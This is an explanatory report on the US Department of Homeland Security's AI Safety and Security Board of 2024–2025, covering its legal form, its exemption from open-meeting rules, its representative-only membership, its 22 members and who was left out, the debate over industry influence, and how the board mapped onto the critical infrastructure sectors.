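# The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, 2024–2025

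## The executive order and the board's legal form, October 2023 to April 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was a committee of 22 chief executives, civil rights leaders, public officials and academics that advised the US Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in critical infrastructure. President Joe Biden called for it in an executive order of 30 October 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced it on 26 April 2024. DHS dismissed its members on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and terminated the board effective 7 March.

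### Why Homeland Security

Congress created DHS in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and put border control, airport security, disaster relief and other work under one secretary. Protecting infrastructure was part of the department's job from the start. Since 2018 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS, has done most of that work.

Congress defined "critical infrastructure" in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as the systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government divides it into 16 sectors, including energy, water, transport, finance, hospitals, food, communications, dams and nuclear plants. Each sector has a federal agency that looks after its security, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for the electricity grid.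 Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and DHS can give them orders only in some cases, so it deals with them mostly through guidelines, warnings and committees.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, assigned work on AI to departments across the government. Section 4.3 covers critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and most of its provisions involve the Secretary of Homeland Security, then Alejandro Mayorkas. Agencies that oversee a sector had 90 days, until late January 2024, to send him an assessment of how AI might make that sector more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and they had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Mayorkas had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into the safety guidelines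 that infrastructure owners use. The White House, in consultation with him, had a further 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

The instruction to set up the board comes straight after this. Biden gave no reason for it, but its position suggests that the board was meant to give the department outside advice on the technology. The department had to collect risk assessments from every sector and turn them into guidelines, and perhaps one day into rules.

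The most powerful AI models were mostly the responsibility of the Commerce Department rather than DHS. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could, for instance, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to report how they protected such a model and how it had performed in red-teaming, which is structured testing for flaws and dangerous abilities. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether AI could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. DHS dealt with organizations that use AI, such as power companies and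 hospitals. At least on paper, the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up in 2023 to test advanced models, was a more obvious contact than DHS for researchers studying loss of control.

### What Biden asked for

The order describes the board in two sentences, in section 4.3(a)(v). In the first, Biden told the secretary to establish it as an advisory committee under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Under the second, the board was to include "AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate". It was to advise the secretary and the federal government's "critical infrastructure community" on "improving security, resilience, and incident response related to AI usage in critical infrastructure".

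The instruction to establish the board sets no deadline, though the four before it in the section all do, and it doesn't specify the number of members, their term of office or a chair. The phrase "as appropriate" left the secretary to decide how many people to take from each source. The list of sources omits civil society, which is a little odd, since Biden wrote at the top of the same order that the effort had to include it, and told agencies to take account of labour unions as well. DHS still put civil rights leaders on the board, which it could do because a board that must "include" certain experts may also include other people.

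The word "usage" limits the board more than anything else in the passage, because it points to AI in use at utilities, railways and banks rather than to which new models companies should build.

Biden did not define "AI expert" either, and in 2023 the phrase could mean very different people. Engineers and executives at AI companies knew the systems first-hand but also had products to sell. Catastrophic-risk researchers, who worked in universities, small non-profit institutes and some of the companies, studied how advanced AI could cause mass harm, for instance by escaping human control or helping someone make a weapon. Researchers and advocates on discrimination and civil rights studied existing harms, such as hiring programs that screen out minority applicants and face-recognition systems that make more mistakes on dark skin. Security specialists studied how attackers might break into AI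 systems or use them to break into something else. Governments were taking advice from all of these groups. The groups overlapped (the heads of several AI companies had signed a public warning about human extinction in May 2023), but they disagreed, sometimes bitterly, about which harms a government should deal with first. Biden's order addresses all of these concerns. It includes evasion of human control in its definition of a dual-use model, covers discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare in its guiding principles, and deals with cyber attacks throughout section 4. But a secretary told to find "AI experts" could have filled most of the board from any one of these groups and still obeyed the order.

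### The notice of 29 April 2024

DHS took almost six months to establish the board. It filed the founding document, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), with the Federal Register on the morning of 26 April 2024, the day it announced the board. The one-page notice appeared in print on 29 April under docket number DHS-2023-0049.

DHS founded the board under both Biden's executive order and section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did with this one in January 2025. Section 871, codified at 6 U.S.C. § 451 ("Advisory committees"), is a statute that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set up any advisory committee he or she considers necessary. The board's legal existence therefore did not depend on the order, and a later secretary could have kept the board or founded another without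 an executive order.

The board's duties were "solely advisory" and, under the DHS notice, "extend only" to submitting information, advice and recommendations to the secretary. Biden had wanted the board to advise the wider infrastructure community too, but under the notice any advice its members had for a water utility or a bank had to go through the secretary. DHS was less restrictive about subject matter. The board could take up "emergent risks", guidance on reducing threats, and guardrails for how infrastructure owners use AI, and DHS added that the list was not exhaustive. It wanted advice that would reduce the risks to infrastructure from AI's use, a phrase broad enough to cover use by attackers as well as operators.

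The board could have up to 35 members besides the secretary, which is large for a body of this kind. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), gives a median of 16 members across the 896 federal committees reviewed for 2020. DHS filled 22 of the seats. Members had two-year terms, which the secretary could renew twice, for six years at most. But they served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", who could remove any of them at any time without giving a reason.

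By statute, a committee established under section 871 ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing. Each extension can last up to two years, and there is no limit on the number of extensions. Without one, the board would have ended in April 2026. DHS also provided that all appointments would end if the board did.

The board depended heavily on the secretary, who picked the members and the vice chair, chaired the meetings without a vote, received the advice, and could end any appointment or the board itself. In the notice, DHS stated that it was not soliciting members, and it did not name the people who would serve. Section 871 requires the secretary to publish a notice "identifying its purpose and membership", and DHS evidently took that to mean a description of the kinds of members the board would have. It released the list of 22 members in its announcement.

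### The exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most committees of outsiders that advise the US government operate under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. One of the main concerns behind the act was that special interests had too much influence over federal decision makers, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Nazzaro, 2008), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Congress responded partly with a rule about who sits on a committee, but mostly with rules about what the public gets to see.

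A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Whoever creates the committee must also include provisions to keep special interests and the agency that appoints the members from improperly influencing its advice.

The rules on openness, which Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe, are more detailed. Before it meets, a committee files a charter stating its mission, duties and approximate meeting frequency. The agency announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead, with a summary of the agenda. The public may attend, and anyone may submit a written statement. The minutes must list everyone present, describe each matter discussed and how the committee resolved it, and include copies of every document the committee received, issued or approved. The chair certifies that the minutes are accurate. If the committee writes a report,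 a copy goes to the Library of Congress, where anyone can read it.

None of this applied to the board. Section 871 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to exempt a committee from the act if he publishes a notice, and Mayorkas did so. DHS twice gave the reason as "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved", without elaborating.

DHS could have run the board under the act and closed the meetings where sensitive matters came up. A board on infrastructure might need to hear where a water system is weak, or how a tester had used an AI model to get into a control room's computers, and no utility or AI company would volunteer such things in front of reporters. As Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, the act lets an agency close all or part of a meeting on any of ten grounds, including the protection of trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The agency must still announce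 the meeting and mark it as closed, and someone must keep minutes. The full exemption also freed DHS from the announcements, the minutes and the duty to open records, and the notice gave no argument for needing that.

So the public had no right to advance notice of the board's meetings, or to learn afterwards who had attended, what they discussed, what papers the companies had provided, who had objected, or which recommendations the secretary had chosen not to adopt. Publishing any of this was now up to DHS, though people could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions.

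The board should be compared with how committees under the act work in practice, though. Stuessy and Marchsteiner cite a 2020 audit in which the Government Accountability Office found that some were not keeping minutes properly. Gatherings for "preparatory work", which can include drafting position papers, are also exempt from the rules on open meetings. The balance rule is weak as well because, according to Nazzaro, the courts have left agencies broad discretion over it. The exemption had its greatest effect on records and probably changed little about balance, which DHS voluntarily promised in the notice.

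### Representatives only

DHS also specified in the notice that "Board Members shall be comprised of Representative Members only," and ruled out special government employees in the next sentence. These are the two main ways for an outsider to join a federal committee, and the outsider's intended role is opposite in each.

A special government employee is a temporary adviser whom an agency takes on for personal expertise, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. These advisers must give the government their own honest judgement. Criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to them, though somewhat less strictly than to permanent staff. Nazzaro told Congress that they file a confidential form each year listing sources of income and assets, including those of a spouse and dependent children, but not the amounts.

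Representative members sit on a committee to give the point of view of an organisation or a recognisable group, such as an industry, a union or an environmental movement. They are not government employees of any kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) says they are expected to "represent a particular bias". Agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest, which makes sense because they are invited to represent an interest. According to the Department of Commerce's ethics guide for committee members, *Designation of Federal Advisory Committees SGEs vs Representatives* (2017), representatives file no financial disclosure, may be registered lobbyists and can have an ethics briefing if they ask for one. The only ethics rule the guide applies to them is a ban on misusing government resources, or their place on the committee, for personal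 purposes.

Suppose the secretary asks the board whether power companies should buy AI only from suppliers that pass a certain security test, and one member runs a supplier that already passes. If she is a special government employee, her salary from the firm need not disqualify her, because an exemption covers interests from outside employment. But the exemption doesn't apply if the decision would affect her firm differently from the rest of its class, as this one might, and it never covers her shares in the firm. Without the exemption, she would have to step aside or get a waiver. To grant one, the appointing official must find that the government's need for her outweighs the conflict, or that the conflict is insignificant. If she is instead a representative, she files nothing and can join the discussion and vote.

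Much of the board's advice was bound to be more general than this, and the financial conflict rules cover particular matters more than broad policy. Appointing members as special government employees would still have made a difference. Nazzaro told the subcommittee that such employees generally have to file the form even when their committee deals only with broad questions. The form is confidential, so the public would not have seen it, but DHS's ethics officials would have known what each adviser owned. They had no such record for representatives.

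Section 871 expressly provides for special government employees on committees that the secretary has exempted from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and makes them eligible for conflict-of-interest waivers. DHS could therefore have appointed both special government employees and representatives, but it chose only representatives and gave no reason in the notice.

The choice sits awkwardly with the order, in which Biden asked for AI experts. People usually consult experts to find out what is true, and representatives to find out what their side wants. DHS also emphasized expertise in describing the members it was looking for. It hoped to draw on their "broad-ranging experience and education" and wanted a board "diverse with regard to professional and technical expertise". The Government Accountability Office had been criticizing agencies for mixing the two roles for twenty years. In 2004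 it found that the departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture had appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, including people they asked for advice on the government's behalf. Those departments, Nazzaro said, could not be sure that they had found and dealt with their advisers' conflicts of interest, and an accusation of bias could damage the credibility of a committee's work.

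Whether DHS was misusing the category in the same way depends on what it wanted from the board. If Mayorkas wanted to know what AI companies, utilities and civil rights groups would accept and put into practice, "representative" was the right label. It was also fairly honest, since nobody would mistake the head of an AI company for a neutral judge of AI rules. If he wanted an independent opinion on how dangerous the technology was, and to whom, he had ruled out the kind of member whose job is to give one.

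The label also suits some experts much better than others. A chief executive plainly represents a company and a mayor a city, but it is harder to say whom a university scientist represents who has spent ten years studying how an AI system might deceive its operators. The rule by itself excluded nobody, because DHS could have appointed such a scientist to represent a university or a field of research. But an official who has to fill a committee with representatives will tend to start from a list of organisations and interests, and can easily miss someone with no large organisation behind them.

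The exemption made the lack of conflict checks matter more. If DHS had appointed the members as special government employees, its ethics officials would have reviewed their finances, even if every meeting was closed. If it had put a board of representatives under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, nobody would have reviewed their finances, but outsiders could have watched at least some of the meetings and read the minutes to see what each interest was asking for. DHS used neither check, so outsiders could find out who the members were and whom they worked for, but not what they had asked the secretary to do unless he or one of them disclosed it.

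## The 22 members and the people left out, April 2024

Mayorkas presented the board on Friday 26 April 2024, in a press release and a call with reporters. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reprints the press release. In it, DHS said the board would advise the secretary, infrastructure operators, other companies and "the broader public". The founding notice had promised advice only to the secretary.

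DHS initially asked the board to write recommendations that would help operators of pipelines, power grids, transport and internet services adopt AI safely, and to serve as a forum where DHS, those operators and AI companies could exchange information about security risks. The members would meet in early May, then every three months. DHS also wanted help against hostile states. It cited its 2024 threat assessment, in which it had warned that AI tools could make cyber attacks on pipelines and railways larger, faster and harder to detect, and that China was developing AI that could weaken American cyber defences.

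On the call, Mayorkas told reporters that this was "not a board that will be focused on theory", according to Shepardson's Reuters report, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. He wanted practical solutions for putting AI to use. He was vaguer about what DHS was already doing to protect infrastructure from AI, and promised more announcements later. A reporter asked about the robocalls that had used an AI imitation of Biden's voice to reach New Hampshire voters before the state's January primary. According to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*, Mayorkas answered that the incident was the reason the country needed the board, then talked about people slightly altering videos and images before the presidential election.

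### The roster

Mayorkas said on the call that he had been personally involved in choosing the members. He did not explain his criteria until a briefing in November. Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that he said he had looked for leaders in their fields who together "would represent each integral part of the ecosystem" behind AI in infrastructure. The table gives the members' posts as DHS listed them in April. The grouping in the last column is not the department's.

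| Member | Post in April 2024 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI | Technology company |
| Dario Amodei | CEO and co-founder, Anthropic | Technology company |
| Jensen Huang | President and CEO, Nvidia | Technology company |
| Arvind Krishna | Chairman and CEO, IBM | Technology company |
| Satya Nadella | Chairman and CEO, Microsoft | Technology company |
| Shantanu Narayen | Chair and CEO, Adobe | Technology company |
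| Sundar Pichai | CEO, Alphabet | Technology company |
| Chuck Robbins | Chair and CEO, Cisco; chair, Business Roundtable | Technology company |
| Adam Selipsky | CEO, Amazon Web Services | Technology company |
| Lisa Su | Chair and CEO, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | Technology company |
| Ed Bastian | CEO, Delta Air Lines | Other company |
| Vicki Hollub | President and CEO, Occidental Petroleum | Other company |
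| Kathy Warden | Chair, CEO and president, Northrop Grumman | Other company |
| Bruce Harrell | Mayor of Seattle; chair, Technology and Innovation Committee, US Conference of Mayors | Public official |
| Wes Moore | Governor of Maryland | Public official |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Public official |
| Alexandra Reeve Givens | President and CEO, Center for Democracy and Technology | Civil rights or civil liberties group |
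| Damon Hewitt | President and executive director, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Civil rights or civil liberties group |
| Maya Wiley | President and CEO, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Civil rights or civil liberties group |
| Rumman Chowdhury | CEO, Humane Intelligence | Research or testing organisation |
| Nicol Turner Lee | Senior fellow and director, Center for Technology Innovation, Brookings Institution | Research or testing organisation |
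| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director, Stanford Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Institute | University |

Of the 22 members, ten ran technology companies and three ran other large companies, giving business 13 seats. Three were public officials, and the other six came from civil rights groups, research organisations and a university.

Four of the ten technology companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft, built large AI models. Federal News Network described them as the four major American AI companies and noted that they had founded the Frontier Model Forum the previous summer to develop standards for such models. Nvidia and AMD design the chips that the models run on. Amazon Web Services rents out computing power, as do Microsoft and Alphabet. IBM, Cisco and Adobe were better known for selling software, services and network equipment to other businesses. Shepardson reported that Mayorkas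 told reporters it was "very important to bring key developers" of the technology onto the board, but that reason applies to perhaps half of the ten.

Technology and infrastructure overlap, because information technology is itself one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A failure at a cloud company can stop work at its customers, and in that sense Selipsky ran infrastructure as much as Bastian did. Outside technology, the board represented few sectors. It had executives from an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. On the call, Mayorkas mentioned financial services and food and agriculture among the sectors the board would help, but he had appointed nobody from a bank, food company, hospital, electricity company or water company. The member closest to being a power or water operator was Harrell, whose city owns its electricity and water utilities. DHS had room for more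 operators, since the notice allowed 13 further members.

Mayorkas praised Harrell and Moore as "already ahead of the curve" in thinking about what AI could do and how to limit its risks, according to an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News. Prabhakar was the only federal official on the board, and an unusual outside adviser because she and Mayorkas worked for the same president. DHS listed second posts for Harrell and for Robbins, who chaired the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Those posts fit the requirement that every board member represent an organisation or interest.

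The other six members are harder to classify. Hewitt and Wiley led long-established civil rights organisations, and Givens led a group that works on privacy, free expression and other rights online. Chowdhury was chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI models for bias and other flaws, so her title alone could wrongly place her among the business leaders. The Record grouped her with "civil rights leaders and academics", which isn't quite right either, since she is a data scientist who had spent much of her career in industry.

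Biden had asked for experts from academia, but Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, was the only member whom DHS listed with a university post. Turner Lee, who directed a research centre at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, could also count as an academic under a broader definition. DHS said the members came from software and hardware companies, infrastructure operators, public office, the civil rights community and academia, but did not say which members belonged to each group.

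### What the members said

The DHS press release included statements from 13 of the 22 members. Altman, Pichai, Huang, Givens, Hewitt, Turner Lee, Moore, Hollub and Warden did not contribute one. Such statements are partly courtesy, and several are hard to tell apart. Narayen, Su, Robbins and Nadella all said they wanted AI to be safe or responsible and looked forward to collaborating. A few others clearly had different technologies in mind.

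Bastian said that AI tools for "crew resourcing and turbulence prediction" were already making air travel more reliable, and that he hoped the board would make sure AI did not disrupt transport or "millions of critical transportation jobs". He was the only one of the 13 to mention jobs, and the board had no union leader.

Krishna talked about defence against hackers, where AI can analyse far more information about threats than people can. Amodei raised safety testing for "frontier AI systems", the most capable general-purpose models, which his own company makes. Testing these models differs from checking a turbulence forecast, which an airline can compare with the actual weather on each flight. A frontier model can do thousands of things its developer never specifically planned, and testers have to search for the dangerous ones.

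Wiley focused on who gets hurt, arguing that any board on AI in infrastructure needed "a civil rights perspective". She warned of bias and hate speech spreading online and stoking fear in "our communities of color". The Record took her to be describing the dangers of AI, but her sentence literally refers to critical infrastructure itself, presumably the communications networks that carry the speech. On either reading, her idea of harm was much wider than a blackout or a grounded plane, and included damage done by a network that was working perfectly.

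Chowdhury also wrote about fairness, and wanted the benefits of AI to reach all Americans. Li called AI "a potent tool" that people must develop with its effects on individuals and society in mind. None of the 13 mentioned AI escaping human control or helping someone make a weapon, though Biden had included both in his order. Amodei came closest, with his reference to testing. The omission is weak evidence of the members' views, because each wrote only a few sentences for a press release about infrastructure, and Amodei, for one, had said a good deal about such dangers elsewhere.

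If board members agree that AI should be "safe" but one is thinking of flight schedules and another of hate speech, they will probably find general principles easier to write than specific rules.

### The missing companies

Mayorkas deliberately left social media companies, including Meta and X, off the board. When a reporter asked why, he called social media "a discrete line of endeavor" that he did not feel was "within the center of what we are focused upon", according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. FedScoop added that these companies are technically outside the 16 sectors. Asked about criticism of Altman, Mayorkas said he had "no hesitation" about choosing him.

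This is a reasonable basis for leaving out a social network, since a board on power grids doesn't obviously need one. But Mayorkas didn't apply it very consistently. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, both had seats. On the same day, he justified the board by citing a fake message from the president and altered videos, many of which people see on social media. Wiley's complaint about hate speech online was also largely about companies that were not on the board.

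The bigger difficulty is that Meta was also one of the main AI developers in the country. Eight days before the announcement, it had released Llama 3, the latest of its large language models. Meta published the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading models secret and let customers use the models only through the companies' or their partners' services.

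This difference matters to infrastructure. A water utility that doesn't want its data to leave the building could run Llama on its own machines. It would then be responsible for keeping the model secure, and if Meta later found a flaw, it couldn't correct every copy in use, as OpenAI can correct a model on its own servers. An attacker could also download the same model and strip out its safeguards. Whether open release helps or harms security, the board had reason to hear from the leading American company that practised it. Mayorkas had wanted "key developers" on the board, and Meta fit that description.

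Elon Musk was also left out. He owned X, but he had also founded a separate AI company, xAI, which had published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March. Mayorkas's explanation covers X but not xAI.

ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported the sharpest complaint, from Joseph Thacker, an engineer and security researcher at the software security company AppOmni. He liked the idea of the board and thought it could spread useful knowledge about how AI systems work, but he saw "a large conflict of interest" in seating companies that sell closed models. He argued that they could advise the government against open models "for 'safety reasons'" when the real effect would be to hurt their competitors. Outsiders have trouble telling sincere safety advice from self-interested advice, because both can help a company's business. With this board it would have been even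 harder, since DHS did not have to publish any minutes.

Thacker was right about the incentive, but the companies on the board were less uniformly committed to closed models than the critics suggested. Google had published the weights of its small Gemma models in February, and Microsoft had done the same with one of its small Phi-3 models three days before the announcement, although DailyAI reported that the models released by OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Anthropic were all proprietary. IBM had launched an alliance with Meta in December 2023 to promote open AI development, and AMD had joined it, so Krishna and Su could have spoken up for open models. But no board member came from a company that openly released its most capable model.

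Mayorkas probably left Meta out because he thought of it as a social media company. DailyAI suggested that the missing names might reflect the government's view of open-source AI, but that reads too much into the list. Mayorkas gave a different reason, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department, which Biden had asked to study open weights, recommended against restricting them for the time being.

"We were snubbed," Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on X on 28 April, in reply to Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity. Benzinga (2024) reproduced the post and presented it as LeCun revealing why Mark Zuckerberg was not on the panel. The article mistakenly called the panel the AI Safety Institute, but the one it described, chosen by Mayorkas and including Altman and Nadella, was the DHS board. LeCun gave no reason in the post, which also doesn't establish whether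 Meta had asked for a seat.

### Changes by November

The first change came on 14 May, 18 days after the announcement, when Amazon said that Selipsky was leaving Amazon Web Services and that Matt Garman, its head of sales and marketing, would replace him (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon AWS CEO Adam Selipsky is out*). Under the founding notice, the secretary appointed each member, so a seat did not pass automatically to a member's successor at work. Garman would have been the natural replacement on a board whose members represented their organizations, but it is unclear whether Mayorkas appointed him.

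The board may have gained a member by November. When DHS published the framework, its guidance on AI in infrastructure, Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported it, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He had named 22 in April. The extra member may have been Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure* (Kirkland, 2024) quoted him praising the framework alongside Krishna, but did not call him a member. Mayorkas may also have been counting himself, since under the notice the board consisted of the representative members and the secretary. Altman, Amodei, Li and Prabhakar were all still on the roster that month, according to FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*.

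The notice also required Mayorkas to select a vice chair for a two-year term. The April list gave none of the 22 members that title, and if he chose one later, the name did not become widely known. Choosing someone from OpenAI would have sent a different signal than choosing someone from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

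## What the membership shows about whose expertise counted

Almost none of the board's 22 members were independent catastrophic-risk researchers, meaning ones who work outside the AI companies. One could argue that the Biden administration therefore thought little of what those researchers knew, on the assumption that a government appoints the people whose knowledge it values.

The claim about the membership is the easiest to check. Its "almost" is unnecessary, because nobody on the board fits the description. Li, Chowdhury and Turner Lee all had research backgrounds, but their main work was on other questions. The Department of Homeland Security had promised in its founding notice to try for a board that reflected "the diversity of the AI community", but it left out a fairly prominent part of that community.

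DHS could easily have found experts concerned about the risk of human extinction from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has written at length on how people might keep control of advanced AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre. Dawn Song, who also signed, works on computer security at Berkeley and would have suited a board on infrastructure well. Mayorkas may have approached people like these, and some may have turned him down, but the membership list would not show that.

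### The laboratory heads

Two board members, Altman and Amodei, had signed the same statement, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists both among the notable signatories, and the centre verified signatures by email or personal contact. Demis Hassabis, who heads Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed. So OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft each had at least one senior person who had publicly taken the risk of extinction seriously.

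The centre sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second. That seems fair, since Altman was an investor before he ran OpenAI, while Amodei's background was about as close to catastrophic-risk research as any chief executive's. Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and much-cited paper on how an AI system might do damage by pursuing a badly chosen objective. One of his co-authors was Paul Christiano, whom the Commerce Department hired in April 2024 to test advanced models.

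Amodei sat on the board for Anthropic. Suppose a power company wants to let an AI model run part of its control room, and Mayorkas asks the board whether any model is reliable enough yet. An independent researcher who says no risks nothing except perhaps some popularity. If Amodei or Altman says no, he is telling the secretary that his own product is unfit for a large and profitable market. He might still say no, but if he says yes, the secretary can't easily tell how much of the answer is based on test results and how much on his company's commercial interest.

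The same goes for remedies. A laboratory head can comfortably recommend safety tests that his company already runs, but he would find it much harder to recommend a pause in training larger models, which some of the outside researchers wanted. Because the rules required members to be representatives, his proper role was to speak for his company.

Laboratory heads do have a large advantage over outsiders, because they see test results for models the public has never used and hear about failures that never reach the newspapers. In 2024 most outside researchers could study only released models, unless a company gave them earlier access. Independence doesn't make researchers neutral, either. They grow attached to theories they have spent years on, and much of the money for research on catastrophic risk came from a small number of donors who were already worried about it.

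The board therefore had members who knew about catastrophic risk and had publicly acknowledged it, but all of them had a company's interests to consider. DHS included advice on dangerous capabilities in the framework it published that November, so the subject was not off limits. Outsiders cannot tell whether Altman or Amodei had any part in that.

### The case that industry had taken over

An appointment may not show whose knowledge a government values. DHS appointed all 22 members as representatives, and a secretary can want representatives for their knowledge, for what their organisations can do, or because leaving them out would cause trouble. Moore, the governor of Maryland, was presumably not chosen for his knowledge of machine learning. DHS nevertheless encouraged people to see the appointments as recognition of expertise. Its press release, which SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, called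 the members "these experts", and McKay's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* reported that Mayorkas emphasized how well they understood the use of AI in infrastructure.

The Associated Press observed that "corporate executives dominate" the board, in a report SecurityWeek carried as *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until she left in a dispute in 2020, criticized the selection after seeing the list. She wrote, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement," as quoted in Runtime's *Foxes guarding the henhouse*.

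Runtime listed Gebru among the people missing from the board, along with Margaret Mitchell, another former Google researcher who had criticized the large companies. It also regretted the absence of anyone from a group like the Allen Institute, a research organisation that thinks AI can do good but wants much more of the research done in the open. It thought companies that had invested billions in AI were very unlikely to recommend substantial restrictions on its use, especially when infrastructure companies had so much money to spend on it.

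Gebru disagrees with the catastrophic-risk researchers and has argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. If the administration had simply sided with researchers on present harms over researchers on future ones, she or someone like her would have been an obvious choice. But DHS appointed neither Gebru nor Russell. Both have technical knowledge, have no AI product to sell, and are willing to say that companies should not build certain things at all. Of the board's members, Chowdhury came nearest to that combination.

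DHS did not regulate AI companies and the board could not make rules, so the usual charge of regulatory capture, that a regulator has started to serve the companies it should be controlling, doesn't quite fit. The companies' influence would have come earlier, in deciding which problems to discuss and what to call safe. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation, and the experts named agenda-setting most often. An advisory board of chief executives that meets in private is a good place to set the agenda, but the closed meetings also make it nearly impossible to show whether capture happened.

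Runtime hoped that the AI specialists DHS was hiring for its own staff might balance the board's advice. DHS wanted 50 of them, and the press release described their work as fighting fentanyl and child abuse, delivering immigration services and securing travel, as well as protecting infrastructure and improving cybersecurity. Some of them could probably have questioned an AI company's claims about its product, but DHS was hiring them mainly for other work.

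The best argument for including the chief executives is that they can commit their companies. If the board agrees that AI developers should warn customers about a serious flaw within a few days, Nadella can order Microsoft to do so, while an independent scientist can only recommend it. Mayorkas made roughly this argument on the day of the announcement when, according to ITPro, he cited the developers' experience and their power over how AI would develop.

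That is a good reason to have some chief executives on the board, but the administration had already obtained promises from eight of the board's ten technology companies without making anyone an adviser. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 on testing their models and sharing information about risks, and Adobe, IBM and Nvidia joined them in September. The other half of the defence, that chief executives know their systems, is weaker. Amodei and a few others had technical backgrounds, but the people who find out how a model fails usually work several levels below the chief executive.

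### Testing the board against the 16 sectors

A more charitable explanation is that a board on infrastructure needed people who run infrastructure. Mayorkas told reporters that AI could make essential services more efficient but that its "errant use" could have a "tremendously debilitating impact", The Record reported. On this view, neither Gebru nor Russell had much to offer, because the board's job was to help pipelines and airlines use AI safely.

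If that was the plan, the board should have included operators from most of the 16 sectors. The table takes its sectors from *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a list kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and matches them to the members' organisations. The matching involved judgement and is generous in the last column.

| Sector | Organisation working mainly in the sector | Looser connection |
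|---|---|---|
| Chemical | None | Occidental's chemicals subsidiary |
| Commercial facilities | None | Sports venues owned by Seattle and Maryland |
| Communications | None | Alphabet's Google Fiber; Cisco's network equipment |
| Critical manufacturing | None | Northrop Grumman's aircraft and spacecraft |
| Dams | None | Seattle's hydroelectric dams |
| Defense industrial base | Northrop Grumman | |
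| Emergency services | None | Seattle's police and fire departments |
| Energy | Occidental Petroleum | Seattle's electricity utility |
| Financial services | None | None obvious |
| Food and agriculture | None | None obvious |
| Government services and facilities | Seattle, Maryland, the White House | |
| Healthcare and public health | None | Maryland's health department |
| Information technology | Ten technology companies | |
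| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | None | None obvious |
| Transportation systems | Delta Air Lines | Maryland's port and airport |
| Water and wastewater | None | Seattle's water utility |

Five sectors had a member whose organisation worked mainly in them. Another eight had some connection to the board, but for dams, emergency services and water the only connection was the mayor of Seattle. Finance, food and nuclear power had nobody. In the press release, Prabhakar described the infrastructure that needed protecting as "our energy system, banking, health care, and communications". An oil company was the only company on the board from any of those four sectors.

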